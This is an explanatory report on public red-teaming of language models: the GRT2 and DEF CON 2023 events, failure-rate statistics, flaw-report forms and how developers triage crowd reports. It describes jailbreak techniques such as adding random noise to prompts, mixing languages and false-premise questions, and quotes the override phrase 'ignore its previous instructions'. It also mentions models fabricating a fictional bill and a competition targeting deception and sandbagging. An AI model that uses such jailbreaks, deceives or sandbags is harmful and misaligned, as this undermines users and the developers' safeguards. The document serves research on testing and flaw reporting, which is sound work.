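Whether the narrower range is worth the extra work depends on what the developer has claimed. If the developer claims that the model refuses 90 percent of malicious requests, three failures in 20 do not contradict the claim, because a model that refused exactly 90 percent would fail three or more times in 20 about a third of the time. Thirty failures in 200 would contradict it, but only narrowly.

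The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but often they aren't. Someone who runs one prompt 200 times learns a lot about that prompt but almost nothing about the class it belongs to. The standard correction divides the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With 20 prompts, 25 runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the 500 outputs carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, so new prompts usually add more information than repeats.

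Selection can mislead even an honest tester, because repeated attempts are likely to produce a failure to screenshot, just as they help a persistent attacker succeed. A tester who tries 100 prompts, each with a 1 percent chance of producing a failure, will see at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If 495 people did this, about 310 of them would find an example, but the developer would learn nothing beyond the 1 percent failure rate it already expected.

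A tester can treat the first failure as a hypothesis. The tester writes new prompts of the same kind, ideally all before running any, and then counts every result, including those where the model behaved well.

### Generative Red Team 2

AI Village publicly tested this standard at Generative Red Team 2 in Las Vegas in August 2024. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with a guard model called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 from a pool of $10,000.

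The same conference's 2023 event rewarded participants for one-off bad outputs. This time, CSET (2024) reported, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad results.

Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes acted as the vendor. They judged each report against OLMo's model card, which they had deliberately filled with claims that no model could live up to. A report would earn a bounty if it led the vendor to change the model card, according to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*. The judges graded reports on three criteria defined in AI Village's *Rubric*.

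| Criterion | What the judges had to decide | Grade to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the behaviour violate the model card and warrant a change to the card or the model? | Violation |
| Consistency | Do published evaluations already cover this behaviour? | Unknown, meaning outside those evaluations |
| Evidence | Did the tester build the dataset soundly, and do its statistics support the claim? | Adequate and sound |

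"Unknown" was a good grade for a report to get, which favoured new information. OLMo's published tests already measured how readily it helped people write malware, so judges scrutinised a report on malware more closely than one on a kind of cybercrime that nobody had tested. Favouring new information makes sense when judges are short of time, but it makes it harder to show that an existing benchmark is wrong, which a developer would surely want to know.

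McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. To get through 200 reports, the judges ran quick checks first and closely reviewed only those that passed. They returned most submissions at the first stage, usually with a standard reply, because the flaw was insignificant. The most common problem was that the participant had shown one example of a well-known failure mode. Because the software logged every prompt and output, participants could not hide the cases where OLMo had behaved well. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

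The organisers changed the original rules after about half a day. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that they raised the award from $50 to $500 for a report that changed the model card, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that violated the card. They wanted to teach security people to argue from rates, but they also wanted newcomers to have something they could achieve. They reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 of the small bounties, most for jailbreaks.

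This created a new problem, because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect a $50 award for each. The guard model made this easier because it was running on a more permissive setting than the organisers expected. By the end of the first day, jailbreaks no longer qualified for the $50 award. A jailbreak could still win $500, but only if it showed a general failure.

McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping limited recognition for single examples and building the main process around systematic violations. Few people seem to have reached the higher standard. The $7,400 paid out could have covered at most fourteen $500 awards, so no more than 7 percent of the reports can have earned one.

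### Two participants who learned the standard

The judges' account describes a participant it calls "the security engineer". He is apparently Dustin Farley, whose *Generative Red Team 2 Review* reports the same winnings of $2,350. He was new to DEF CON and fairly new to language models. On the first day he submitted single prompts that got past the safeguards, sending some from his phone. The judges replied that he needed to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and compare the card's failure rate with the one he had observed. He then went to their table to ask what a model card was.

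The $50 awards encouraged him to continue, and by the end of that day four of his reports had each earned one. He was frustrated when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at three in the morning. The judges asked for more data. Staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute showed him how to run prompts automatically from a notebook, and he came back with new prompts and a comparison of what worked well, less well and not at all.

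This earned him his first $500. The revised model card stated that adding noise to a prompt, such as random characters, could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent. His early reports had shown only that someone could get past the filter, which the Allen Institute already knew. This report gave the size of the effect and a class of inputs that engineers could test again on the next model. He earned another $500 for a weakness in how the model handled cybercrime requests and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would not have persisted without the small payments and the later rise in the standard, though they base this on their interpretation of one person's behavior.

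The other participant they describe, "the policy researcher", was Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, who has also written about the event. He too began with a jailbreak and won a bounty for it. The difference between a vulnerability and a flaw confused him until an organiser explained it, and he concluded that his real target was the model card.

The card implied that OLMo could give advice of any kind and did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer first tried to get the model to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked, but he had to read every answer closely to decide whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist, such as an AI Sanitation Bill in Nevada, for which OLMo supplied a bill number and a summary. The imaginary bill was a clever test because any summary of it had to be a fabrication, which a judge could recognize without legal training.

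He submitted eight prompts with statistics on each. The judges told him he was close but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more and won the prize for best single submission. By his account, the new text in the model card warned that the model might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues describe it as an explicit disclaimer of legal advice. They also mention that other OLMo documentation, which participants never saw, had already ruled out this use.

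### A flaw needs a stated purpose

Shea-Blymyer could make his case only because the Allen Institute had written down what OLMo was for. Most developers instead publish benchmark scores, which don't tell readers what a model is for. In their essay on model cards, McGregor and colleagues ask whether anyone could rely on WildGuard to replace human moderators of English-language social media in South Africa. Readers can't tell from a toxicity score whether they could, or whether the developer ever intended that use. If WildGuard failed at the job, the developer could reply that it had never offered the model for that purpose. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a language model with an ordinary model card cannot be flawed, because it has no stated intent to violate.

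For the event, the vendor panel added a statement of intent to OLMo's model card, describing OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, with WildGuard as a content filter to block harmful uses. This gave participants a huge range of claims to challenge, but the vast majority of reports targeted the filter, perhaps because the participants were hackers.

This standard could reward developers for promising very little. A company could advertise a chatbot to everyone, publish a card that commits it to nothing, and then reject every report. FLARE-AI, a reporting system from Longpre and colleagues, uses a wider definition, where a flaw can violate an implicit policy as well as an explicit one. A tester could then cite the company's advertising or the product's obvious purpose. This would lead to more arguments over what was implied, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

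A developer can also close a report by disclaiming the use without changing the model, which is roughly what happened with legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say the new model card text substantially reduces the likelihood that responsible users will file invented citations, as lawyers did in two known cases. They did not measure this, and a lawyer in a hurry may never read the model card.

They call this approach denylisting, which permits every use until someone shows that it is unsafe. Under the alternative, allowlisting, the developer names the uses it has evidence for and rules out the rest. They expect the best answer to combine the two. Allowlisting would help outside testers more, since the developer would have to produce evidence first and testers would have a definite claim to check. But it differs greatly from how companies sell general-purpose models.

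Even a precise claim can be hard to test. Shea-Blymyer asks what should happen if a card promises that the model refuses 95 percent of toxic questions and a tester finds that it refuses only 90 percent of those about left-handed people. If the 95 percent is an average, some groups are bound to fall below it, so the developer has to state whether the figure applies to each group or only overall. Selection is also a problem here, because a tester who compares 20 groups at the usual 5 percent significance level has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent difference, even if the model treats them all alike.

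### Judging what the judges do not know

Even with a clear model card and a careful report, a developer may not know whether the answers in the report are bad. Shea-Blymyer's jailbreak involved switching between English, Japanese and Korean. On the second day, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had struggled to grade samples in other languages.

This rule was in tension with AI Village's earlier advice to look for people whom existing benchmarks missed, such as the Māori. Participants could still test in English whether OLMo was toxic about Māori people, but they could no longer report how it behaved in the Māori language. The judges lacked absorptive capacity in a literal sense, and the rule they adopted to cope excluded some of the findings they were least likely to make themselves.

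Legal and chemical questions were easier to judge. McGregor and colleagues had legal experts on hand, and the panel worked out for itself whether a given formula described a dangerous substance. Expertise could not settle other cases. Some outputs were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and certain depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. The judges suspect they coped partly because the participants were so alike. The maker of a consumer product would get much more varied reports.

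They suggest that a developer that cannot judge reports about a supported use should consider disclaiming that use and training the model to refuse it. This is sensible for legal advice in a small research model, but as a general rule it could seriously harm users. If a company had no Hausa-speaking doctor on its staff, its model would stop answering medical questions in Hausa, and people with few other sources of advice would lose one. Paying outside specialists to review the occasional report would usually be better, and the cost would be trivial for a large developer.

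### The flaw report form

The OLMo judges spent much of the weekend explaining to one participant after another what a good report looked like. Farley asked for a worked example at any future event, and the judges concluded that they should have had a template. In March 2025, seven months later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed one for general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the template in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

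| Field | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| System | Engineers may otherwise test a version or product in which the failure does not occur |
| Timestamps | Hosted models change without notice, so the date helps to establish what the tester was using |
| Description of the flaw | A transcript alone may not reveal what the tester objects to |
| Steps to reproduce | The developer can check the report without writing back to the tester |
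| Policy violated | The tester has to name a rule or promise, so the reviewer can judge the report against something other than taste |
| Tags | Staff can sort reports and decide which to fix first |
| Statistical validity | The developer learns how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, and not merely that one did |

The statistical field applies only to flaws in a model's outputs, since it would make little sense for a leaked password. The form fills in some fields automatically and leaves others optional. Most of the form would be familiar to anyone who has reported a software bug. The policy and statistical fields do the most to adapt it to AI, and they match the two things the judges asked Farley for on his first day.

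Longpre and colleagues revised the design for FLARE-AI in 2026. The new version has a field for a session identifier, which a developer can use to find the original conversation in its logs. It also records whether the tester has already gone public, which affects how urgent the report is. Of the 12 existing systems they compared, only those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software vulnerabilities, collected information about public disclosure. Severity is now rated separately for individuals and for society, because a model's tendency to flatter users may be harmless in one conversation but serious across millions.

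Outsiders can't supply some information. Academics told the FLARE-AI team that a tester often can't know whether training data or a hidden system prompt caused a failure, and security researchers wanted an "unknown" option for fields that need specialised knowledge. In a few cases, the tester must not send the evidence at all. Possessing or submitting sexual images of children can be a crime even when the images are synthetic, so FLARE-AI refuses such reports and directs people to the proper authorities.

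The main trade-off is how long to make the form. The form run by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security bounty form has seven. FLARE-AI requires six and offers up to 30. Steps to reproduce and statistical evidence are optional, so a valid report can give the developer little more information than a screenshot would. The designers made these fields optional because security researchers had warned that a long list of required fields would put people off.

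There is little evidence so far on whether any of this helps. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Before the release, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about ambiguous terms and missing options led to changes. These sessions tested whether people could complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI affects the number of reports or how fast developers sort them.

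### Who gets left out

A developer that requires failure rates, fresh prompts and a cited policy will receive fewer but better reports, and some of the reports it loses will be valid. The Spanish speaker who was given the wrong deadline has a valid complaint but only one conversation as evidence, and is unlikely to write 50 test questions and calculate a confidence interval.

Rarer failures take more tries to observe. If a model fails once in 200 tries, a tester needs about 600 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure even once. On a commercial product, sending that many prompts that the safeguards should block can get an account suspended. The OLMo participants had permission, so they did not have this worry.

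They also had a great deal of help. The judges gave individual feedback, volunteers talked participants through their reports, and the UK institute's staff taught the software. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this. Even so, well over half of the participants probably never filed a report, given that Farley alone filed at least eleven of the 200. Nobody has published an account by someone who gave up, and the two detailed accounts by participants come from prize-winners. Those accounts show that a newcomer can learn the standard in a weekend, but not how many can't. Farley lost one report because he ran out of time to count his results.

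Some of the burden turned out to be unnecessary. After the first day, AI Village told participants that they would need the automated tools to change the model card. But most of the reports the judges accepted came through the simple web interface, after judges and participants had worked out other ways to gather the evidence. The judges thought the most valuable missing feature was a way for testers to label each output as safe or unsafe as they worked, which would have spared people like Farley the counting.

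Developers could take over much of the remaining work. Testers are well placed to notice a failure and explain why it matters, but developers can run 200 variations in minutes, at little cost and with no risk of a ban. Developers could reasonably accept a single conversation if the tester identifies the promise it broke, then measure how often the failure happens. Testers who want a large reward could still measure this themselves, as they did for $500 in Las Vegas.

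This arrangement is weak because a developer may prefer not to find out whether a problem is common, and a tester with one example can't prove that it is. Developers could partly address this by telling the tester how many variations they ran and how many failed. The tester who found the Spanish-deadline flaw would then know whether it was a fluke, and could dispute those figures if they looked wrong.

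## Large crowds and the developer's capacity to sort reports

If a developer agrees to measure failure rates for testers who send only one conversation, its workload grows with every tester who joins. A crowd of two thousand can find failures that ten contracted experts would miss, but the developer's staff have to read the crowd's submissions.

### What a crowd adds

Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, said in 2023 that a company can't red-team at scale internally and needs people with different backgrounds to attack a model from different angles. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, which quotes him, describes several such testers. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student and native German speaker, gave models the same prompts in English and German and found that they were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German. Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts non-profit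 in Tulsa, asked about William H. Murray, a politician from Oklahoma's early years as a state. He got a flattering text about Murray's supposed support for Native Americans that omitted his role in passing racist segregation laws.

An organiser interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) recruited community college students because, he said, every college has its own odd local industries and problems, which give people unusual things to test.

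Larger crowds find rarer failures, but they also send more duplicate reports of common ones. Suppose one tester in a thousand would find a certain flaw. A group of 100 independent testers has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and a group of 2,000 has about an 86 percent chance. But if one tester in ten would find another flaw, the larger group will report it about 200 times, and the developer has to handle those reports as well to get the rare finding.

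Crowds also send reports of known failures, reports that turn out to be wrong, and reports that nobody at the developer has the expertise to judge. The last group is the hardest to handle, because hiring more people with the same expertise as the current staff does not help.

In the 1990 article that made absorptive capacity a standard idea in management research, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that this capacity depends largely on what a firm already knows about related subjects. They drew partly on the finding in psychology that people learn new material more easily when they can connect it to something familiar. They also pointed out that the employee who first meets an outside idea is often not the one who can use it, so the two must be able to understand each other. Colleagues with the same background talk easily but recognise a narrower range of ideas, so a firm needs both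 some overlap and some variety in what its people know.

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about industrial research, so applying their argument to triage is an inference, but it fits Moreno's finding well. The failure was an omission, so a reviewer who had never heard of Murray would see a polite, fluent biography. The findings that justify inviting a crowd are often those the developer's staff are least able to recognise.

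### The 2023 DEF CON event

The largest early test of open red-teaming took place at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI invited visitors to attack models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days.

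Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as they could. The tasks included making a model get a sum wrong and making it describe an invented ocean or city as real. Participants did not know whose model they were attacking. They submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and judges awarded points. The top three won graphics processors worth about $4,500 each.

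Participants made 2,702 submissions, according to ITPro Today. Judges accepted 76 percent of those claiming faulty maths, 61 percent of those claiming false geography and 45 percent of those claiming legal misinformation, but only 20 percent of those claiming that a chatbot had excused human rights violations. These figures don't measure how often the models failed, because participants who spent half an hour without finding anything submitted nothing.

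Participants also tried an old trick 580 times, telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, and it never worked. They did much better by asking questions with a false premise, such as how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy. This finding was useful because ordinary users make such mistakes without meaning any harm.

Some submissions were hard even for experts to judge. In a task about treating some groups of people as less valuable, one participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. CyberScoop reports that some judges thought the model was describing the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence disagreed, because who gets to be a doctor "is not decided randomly". The judges differed over what should count as a failure, so more knowledge would not have settled the disagreement.

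It is less clear what the developers got from the event. Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote later that month that the results were still being analysed and that the organisers would give the companies the data so they could improve their models. At about the same time, Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the White House office and the Congressional AI Caucus were already among the recipients of information from the event.

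The organisers planned a public report for February 2024 but released it in April, nearly eight months after the event. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces the report's summary, the organisers had sent it to the companies for review before publication, and its authors included people from Google and Cohere. So the developers had seen the general results by April 2024 at the latest. None of these accounts gives the date they received the raw conversations or describes a change a developer made because of the event, though a company may have made one without announcing it.

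The form of the data would have made such a change harder to trace. The conversations the organisers analysed did not name the vendor, and the report treated language models as a class. Some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection, so any comparison would have been rough even if the conversations had been labelled. Companies had also needed some persuading to take part. Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, told CyberScoop that the agreements with them were more constraining than he would have liked. A developer could presumably have found its own model's conversations in its logs, but an outsider could not tell from the public data which company needed to fix which problems.

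The data had one documented later use, though not by a developer. Singh and colleagues report that it became the basis of a bug bounty programme in 2024. The event also had aims other than getting flaws fixed. Several of their interviewees valued it for showing the public how easily a chatbot goes wrong, which did not require a response from the developers.

### Later competitions

AI Village's 2024 event, which tested OLMo, had fewer than a quarter as many participants as its 2023 event, and a panel had the authority to change the model card. Other organisers still used large crowds but changed the task or how they selected testers.

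*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024. The first was online and open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. It was part of a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and used three language models, each with a specific job. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and TV guide to reveal spoilers. Giving each model a specific job makes reports much easier to judge, because everyone knows what the model is supposed to do.

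The second exercise ran for three days at an American security conference. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online round and split them into two teams. Four companies had applied to have their office software tested, and the teams looked for failures in six categories of risk. They also assessed whether the government's list of risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.

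The third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested models for bias in nine languages and countries across Asia and the Pacific. Its results supplied data for new benchmarks, which Singapore's government is developing further. This is a sensible use of a crowd's output, because every developer can use a benchmark without reading 500 separate reports.

Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for the organisers, consider the approach effective and scalable. They do not report how many findings reached the companies or what changed as a result. The four companies that applied to be tested were presumably more eager than most to hear about their failures, much like the firms in Szulanski's sample.

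In August 2025, OpenAI ran its own competition for its open-weight gpt-oss models on the competition site Kaggle. According to *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025), the prize pool was $500,000 and a judging panel considered only "novel" vulnerabilities. OpenAI was interested in behaviour such as deception, leaking data through tools, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

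Rewarding only new findings reduces duplicates, but testers need to know which flaws have already been found. Weedon points out that it was unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had addressed them. She also asks whether the findings would lead to meaningful changes or only to documentation. OpenAI's stated plan was that each new issue could become a reusable test. That may be the most it could promise for these open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded or force them to install a fix.

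### How instructions shape what people look for

Organisers influence what a crowd finds by telling people what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to long documents with categories and rules.

They then tested how much such differences matter, using an AI attacker in place of a human crowd. They took the instructions from five exercises with human testers, including competitions run by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For example, the broadest version for physical harm named only physical harm, the middle one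 named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making the poison ricin. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a usable result. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| How precisely they name the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
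| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate these influences. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. A low count of psychological harms in an exercise may therefore reflect the organisers' instructions as much as the chatbot.

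The averages combine some very different results. On the strongest of the five models, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time under broad instructions and about 5 percent under the two more specific versions, probably because naming something like ricin triggered its safeguards. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions worked best across the five models.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence. These features varied only between the five original texts, so something else about those texts may explain the difference. The main patterns held when the team used a leading commercial model as the attacker, but no one has yet repeated the experiment with people.

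A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily make a set of reports more useful. Two thousand people who read the same worked example might well each submit a variation on it. Definitions of harm lowered the success rate in this experiment, but they might save a developer time by giving testers and judges the same standard. The experiment did not measure duplicates or the time spent sorting reports.

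### What software security shows about volume

Software maintainers have dealt with large numbers of outside reports for longer than AI developers have, and there are public records of what they fixed. The preprint *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compiles many of these records. Its figures cover bugs in code, which engineers can usually locate and patch, rather than flaws in a model's behaviour.

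One encouraging case is Google's Chrome team, which fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days between 2020 and 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took only 16 to 26 days. So a large, well-funded team got no slower in a year when the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities in all software more than doubled. But these medians cover only the bugs that Chrome's team fixed, so they don't reflect reports that nobody acted on.

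The share of reports that maintainers fix at all varies enormously.

| How the reports arrived | Source of the reports | Number | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Curated | Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters | 376 | 93% |
| Curated | Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| In bulk | syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
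| In bulk, after review by a security firm | Anthropic | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk, sent directly | Anthropic | 3,216 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW, an AI agent, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Across the programmes compared, outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26 percent of the reports they received in bulk and 58 to 94 percent of curated ones. The syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023, so the low rate for bulk reports predates the current wave of AI bug-finding. Anthropic's two figures suggest that an outside check before sending reports may help a great deal. But Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the severity, validity and age of their reports, so the method of delivery can't explain the whole difference in fix rates. Maintainers had also had little time to fix some of the 2026 reports.

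AI has changed the quality of reports as well as their number. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed only about 5 percent of the reports they received in 2025. In 2026, curl's lead maintainer described a high volume of good reports, and maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, had confirmed 97 percent of theirs. This is better than the flood of junk that Bugcrowd saw, but it still strains the people who handle reports, because a triager can dismiss nonsense in a minute, while a valid report may need days of an engineer's time. Duplicates also continue to arrive. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

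AI developers should expect something similar, since AI agents can write jailbreaks as well as hunt for bugs. The size of the effect on their own bounty programmes is unknown because they do not publish comparable figures.

### A queue that never empties

In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 200 reports a week, and each takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, but the developer's two reviewers have only 30 hours each. They read 120 reports a week and leave 80 unread, so the backlog reaches 800 after ten weeks.

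A single event can also create a backlog all at once. At this rate, the 2,702 submissions from DEF CON would take both reviewers more than 22 weeks to review, even if nothing else came in.

Suppose that of the 200 weekly reports, 90 are invalid, 60 repeat another report, 30 describe flaws the developer already knows about, and 20 are valid and new. If the reviewers pick reports at random, they will read 12 of those 20 on average. The table shows how four common remedies would change that average if each worked perfectly.

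| Remedy | Reports left to review | Unread each week | New valid findings read, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 12 |
| Reputation scores, if proven testers send 14 of the 20 | 200 | 80 | 15 |
| Reputation scores, if proven testers send 6 of the 20 | 200 | 80 | 9 |
| Automatic deduplication | 140 | 20 | 17 |
| Public list of known flaws | 170 | 50 | 14 |
| Deduplication and public list together | 110 | 0 | 20 |
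| Invitation only, if invited testers send 60 reports and 8 of the 20 | 60 | 0 | 8 |

Reputation scores put reports from testers with a good record first in the queue. In the example, proven testers send half of all reports, so the reviewers read all 100 of theirs and then 20 of the others. This helps only if proven testers send more than half of the new valid findings, which is no longer a safe assumption. Lbath and colleagues found that first-time finders received 70 percent of the named credits in public vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 51 percent in 2025. A finder who is new to those records may not be new to a particular company, but a score would still push someone like Moreno, who has one good finding and no history, to the back. A developer could reduce this problem by reserving some reviewing time for newcomers.

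Automatic deduplication groups similar reports so that a reviewer reads one from each group. But reports with similar wording can describe different failures. Software could easily merge the Spanish-deadline report with an earlier one about a wrong deadline in English, and an engineer might then fix the English answer and close both reports. Repeats are also informative, since 200 people finding the same flaw suggests that users will too. It is better to keep repeats in the group, with a count and a note of anything unusual about each, than to delete them.

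A public list of known flaws saves both testers and reviewers wasted effort, and it would have answered Weedon's question about what counted as novel. But the entries are hard to word. If one said "may give incorrect dates", the tester with the Spanish finding would assume the developer already knew and be less likely to report it. A more precise entry for a jailbreak could serve as instructions for attackers. A list can also discourage people from reporting that an old flaw has become worse or has come back after a fix. It also has no effect on testers who never read it, so the actual reduction would be smaller than 30 reports a week.

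Invitation-only tiers make the queue easiest to clear but miss the most new flaws. In the example, the reviewers read every report with 30 hours to spare, yet they learn of fewer new flaws than they would by picking reports at random from the open queue. Real invited testers might do far better, especially on biological or cyber risks, where few members of the public could contribute much. But inviting people for their past success favours those who are good at the tasks that past programmes rewarded. The American exercises in 2024 found a reasonable compromise by holding an open round first and choosing the smaller team from it, although people who are good at getting a TV guide to reveal spoilers may not be as good at testing office software.

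Bounty programmes have also tried requiring proof with each report. Lbath and colleagues found two programmes that had adopted this rule, but they found no measurement of its effect. They recommend that programmes spend more on review and fixes than on further findings. In the example, a third reviewer would cut the number of unread reports from 80 to 20 without filtering any out.

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, it can check how many valid findings it is losing. Deduplication and a public list together leave the two reviewers with five spare hours a week, enough to read ten of the reports that the software set aside. If they pick these at random and five of the first 100 contain valid new findings, the loss rate is about 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 11 percent. Some of the sample should go to people outside the team, such as a historian or a native speaker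 of the relevant language, because the usual reviewers could easily miss the same finding twice.

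## Causal ambiguity in tracing a failure to its source

An accepted report shows that certain inputs led to a bad output, but it rarely shows which part of the system was responsible. An engineer then has to find the cause, and if they guess wrong, the fix may change something that had nothing to do with the failure.

### Causal ambiguity in management research

*Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) models causal ambiguity as a firm's uncertainty about how efficient it will be, which it can't resolve before entering a market. Some entrants do well and others badly, and the gap in profits persists even though any firm may enter. A developer tracing a failure is better off because it can rerun its own system with one part changed, as often as it likes.

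A later study, *Ambiguity and the process of knowledge transfer in strategic alliances* (Simonin, 1999), examined where the ambiguity comes from, using survey data from 147 multinationals on technology transfer between partner firms. The complexity of the knowledge, how much of it was tacit (know-how that people can't easily put into words), the recipient's prior experience, and the cultural and organisational distance between partners all affected transfer only through ambiguity. If the same is true of red-teaming, a developer can make a complicated attack easier to learn from by finding out which parts of it matter, without making the attack simpler. But this was a single survey of firms that had chosen to work together, so it is suggestive at best for a stranger's jailbreak report.

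People inside a firm can be unsure of causes too. King and Zeithaml (2001), in *Competencies and firm performance*, studied 224 executives in 17 organisations and considered how top and middle managers may experience this ambiguity differently. They distinguished uncertainty about the link between a competency and its results from uncertainty about the competency itself. Ambrosini and Bowman (2010), in *The impact of causal ambiguity on competitive advantage and rent appropriation*, draw a similar distinction between "linkage ambiguity" and "characteristic ambiguity".

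Jailbreak reports can suffer from both linkage ambiguity and characteristic ambiguity. In the jailbreak that combined a persona, Zulu and a safety preamble, the linkage is ambiguous if nobody knows which ingredient worked. The characteristic is ambiguous if the persona is what worked but the tester can't explain what made it convincing. An engineer can reduce linkage ambiguity by removing one ingredient at a time, but probably needs to watch the tester work to reduce characteristic ambiguity.

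The tester and the developer also each lack information that the other has. The tester can't see the system prompt, the guard model or the documents that the system retrieved. The developer sees the prompt that worked, but often not the many that failed before it or the tester's reasons for each change. The failed attempts are valuable because they show which changes made no difference.

### The possible sources of one failure

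A commercial chatbot consists of a model and other software, and several of its parts can cause the same error. The table shows how each might make the benefits chatbot give a wrong deadline in Spanish.

| Possible source | How it could produce the wrong date | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old web pages about the benefit outnumber current ones in Spanish | Ask the model with no documents or tools attached |
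| Fine-tuning | Graders who read little Spanish rewarded fluent but wrong answers | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning |
| System prompt | It lists current deadlines under the English names of the benefits only | Add the Spanish names |
| Guard model | It blocks the correct answer as legal advice, and the system falls back on a vaguer one | Read the guard model's decisions in the log |
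| Retrieved documents | The agency updated its English page but not its Spanish one | Supply the English page instead |
| Tools | A date calculator reads day and month in the wrong order | Repeat the call to the tool on its own |
| Sampling settings | A high temperature makes unlikely dates more common | Repeat the question at a temperature of zero |
| Silent version change | The developer replaced the model after the tester's conversation | Repeat the question on the version from that day |

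An ordinary software bug is usually easier to trace than a failure in an AI model. The same input tends to produce the same error, and the error message often includes the line of code where the program stopped. If it doesn't, an engineer can test the middle version in the history of changes, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and repeat until one change is left. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 changes.

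The same search can work for a chatbot if the developer has kept every version of every part, but it may end at the training of a new model, a single change that altered billions of numbers at once. None of those numbers is a readable rule for handling Spanish deadlines. The contrast with ordinary software has exceptions. Some software bugs are hard to trace because they appear only when two processes happen to run in a certain order, and an AI failure caused by a faulty date calculator is an ordinary bug that can be fixed in the usual way.

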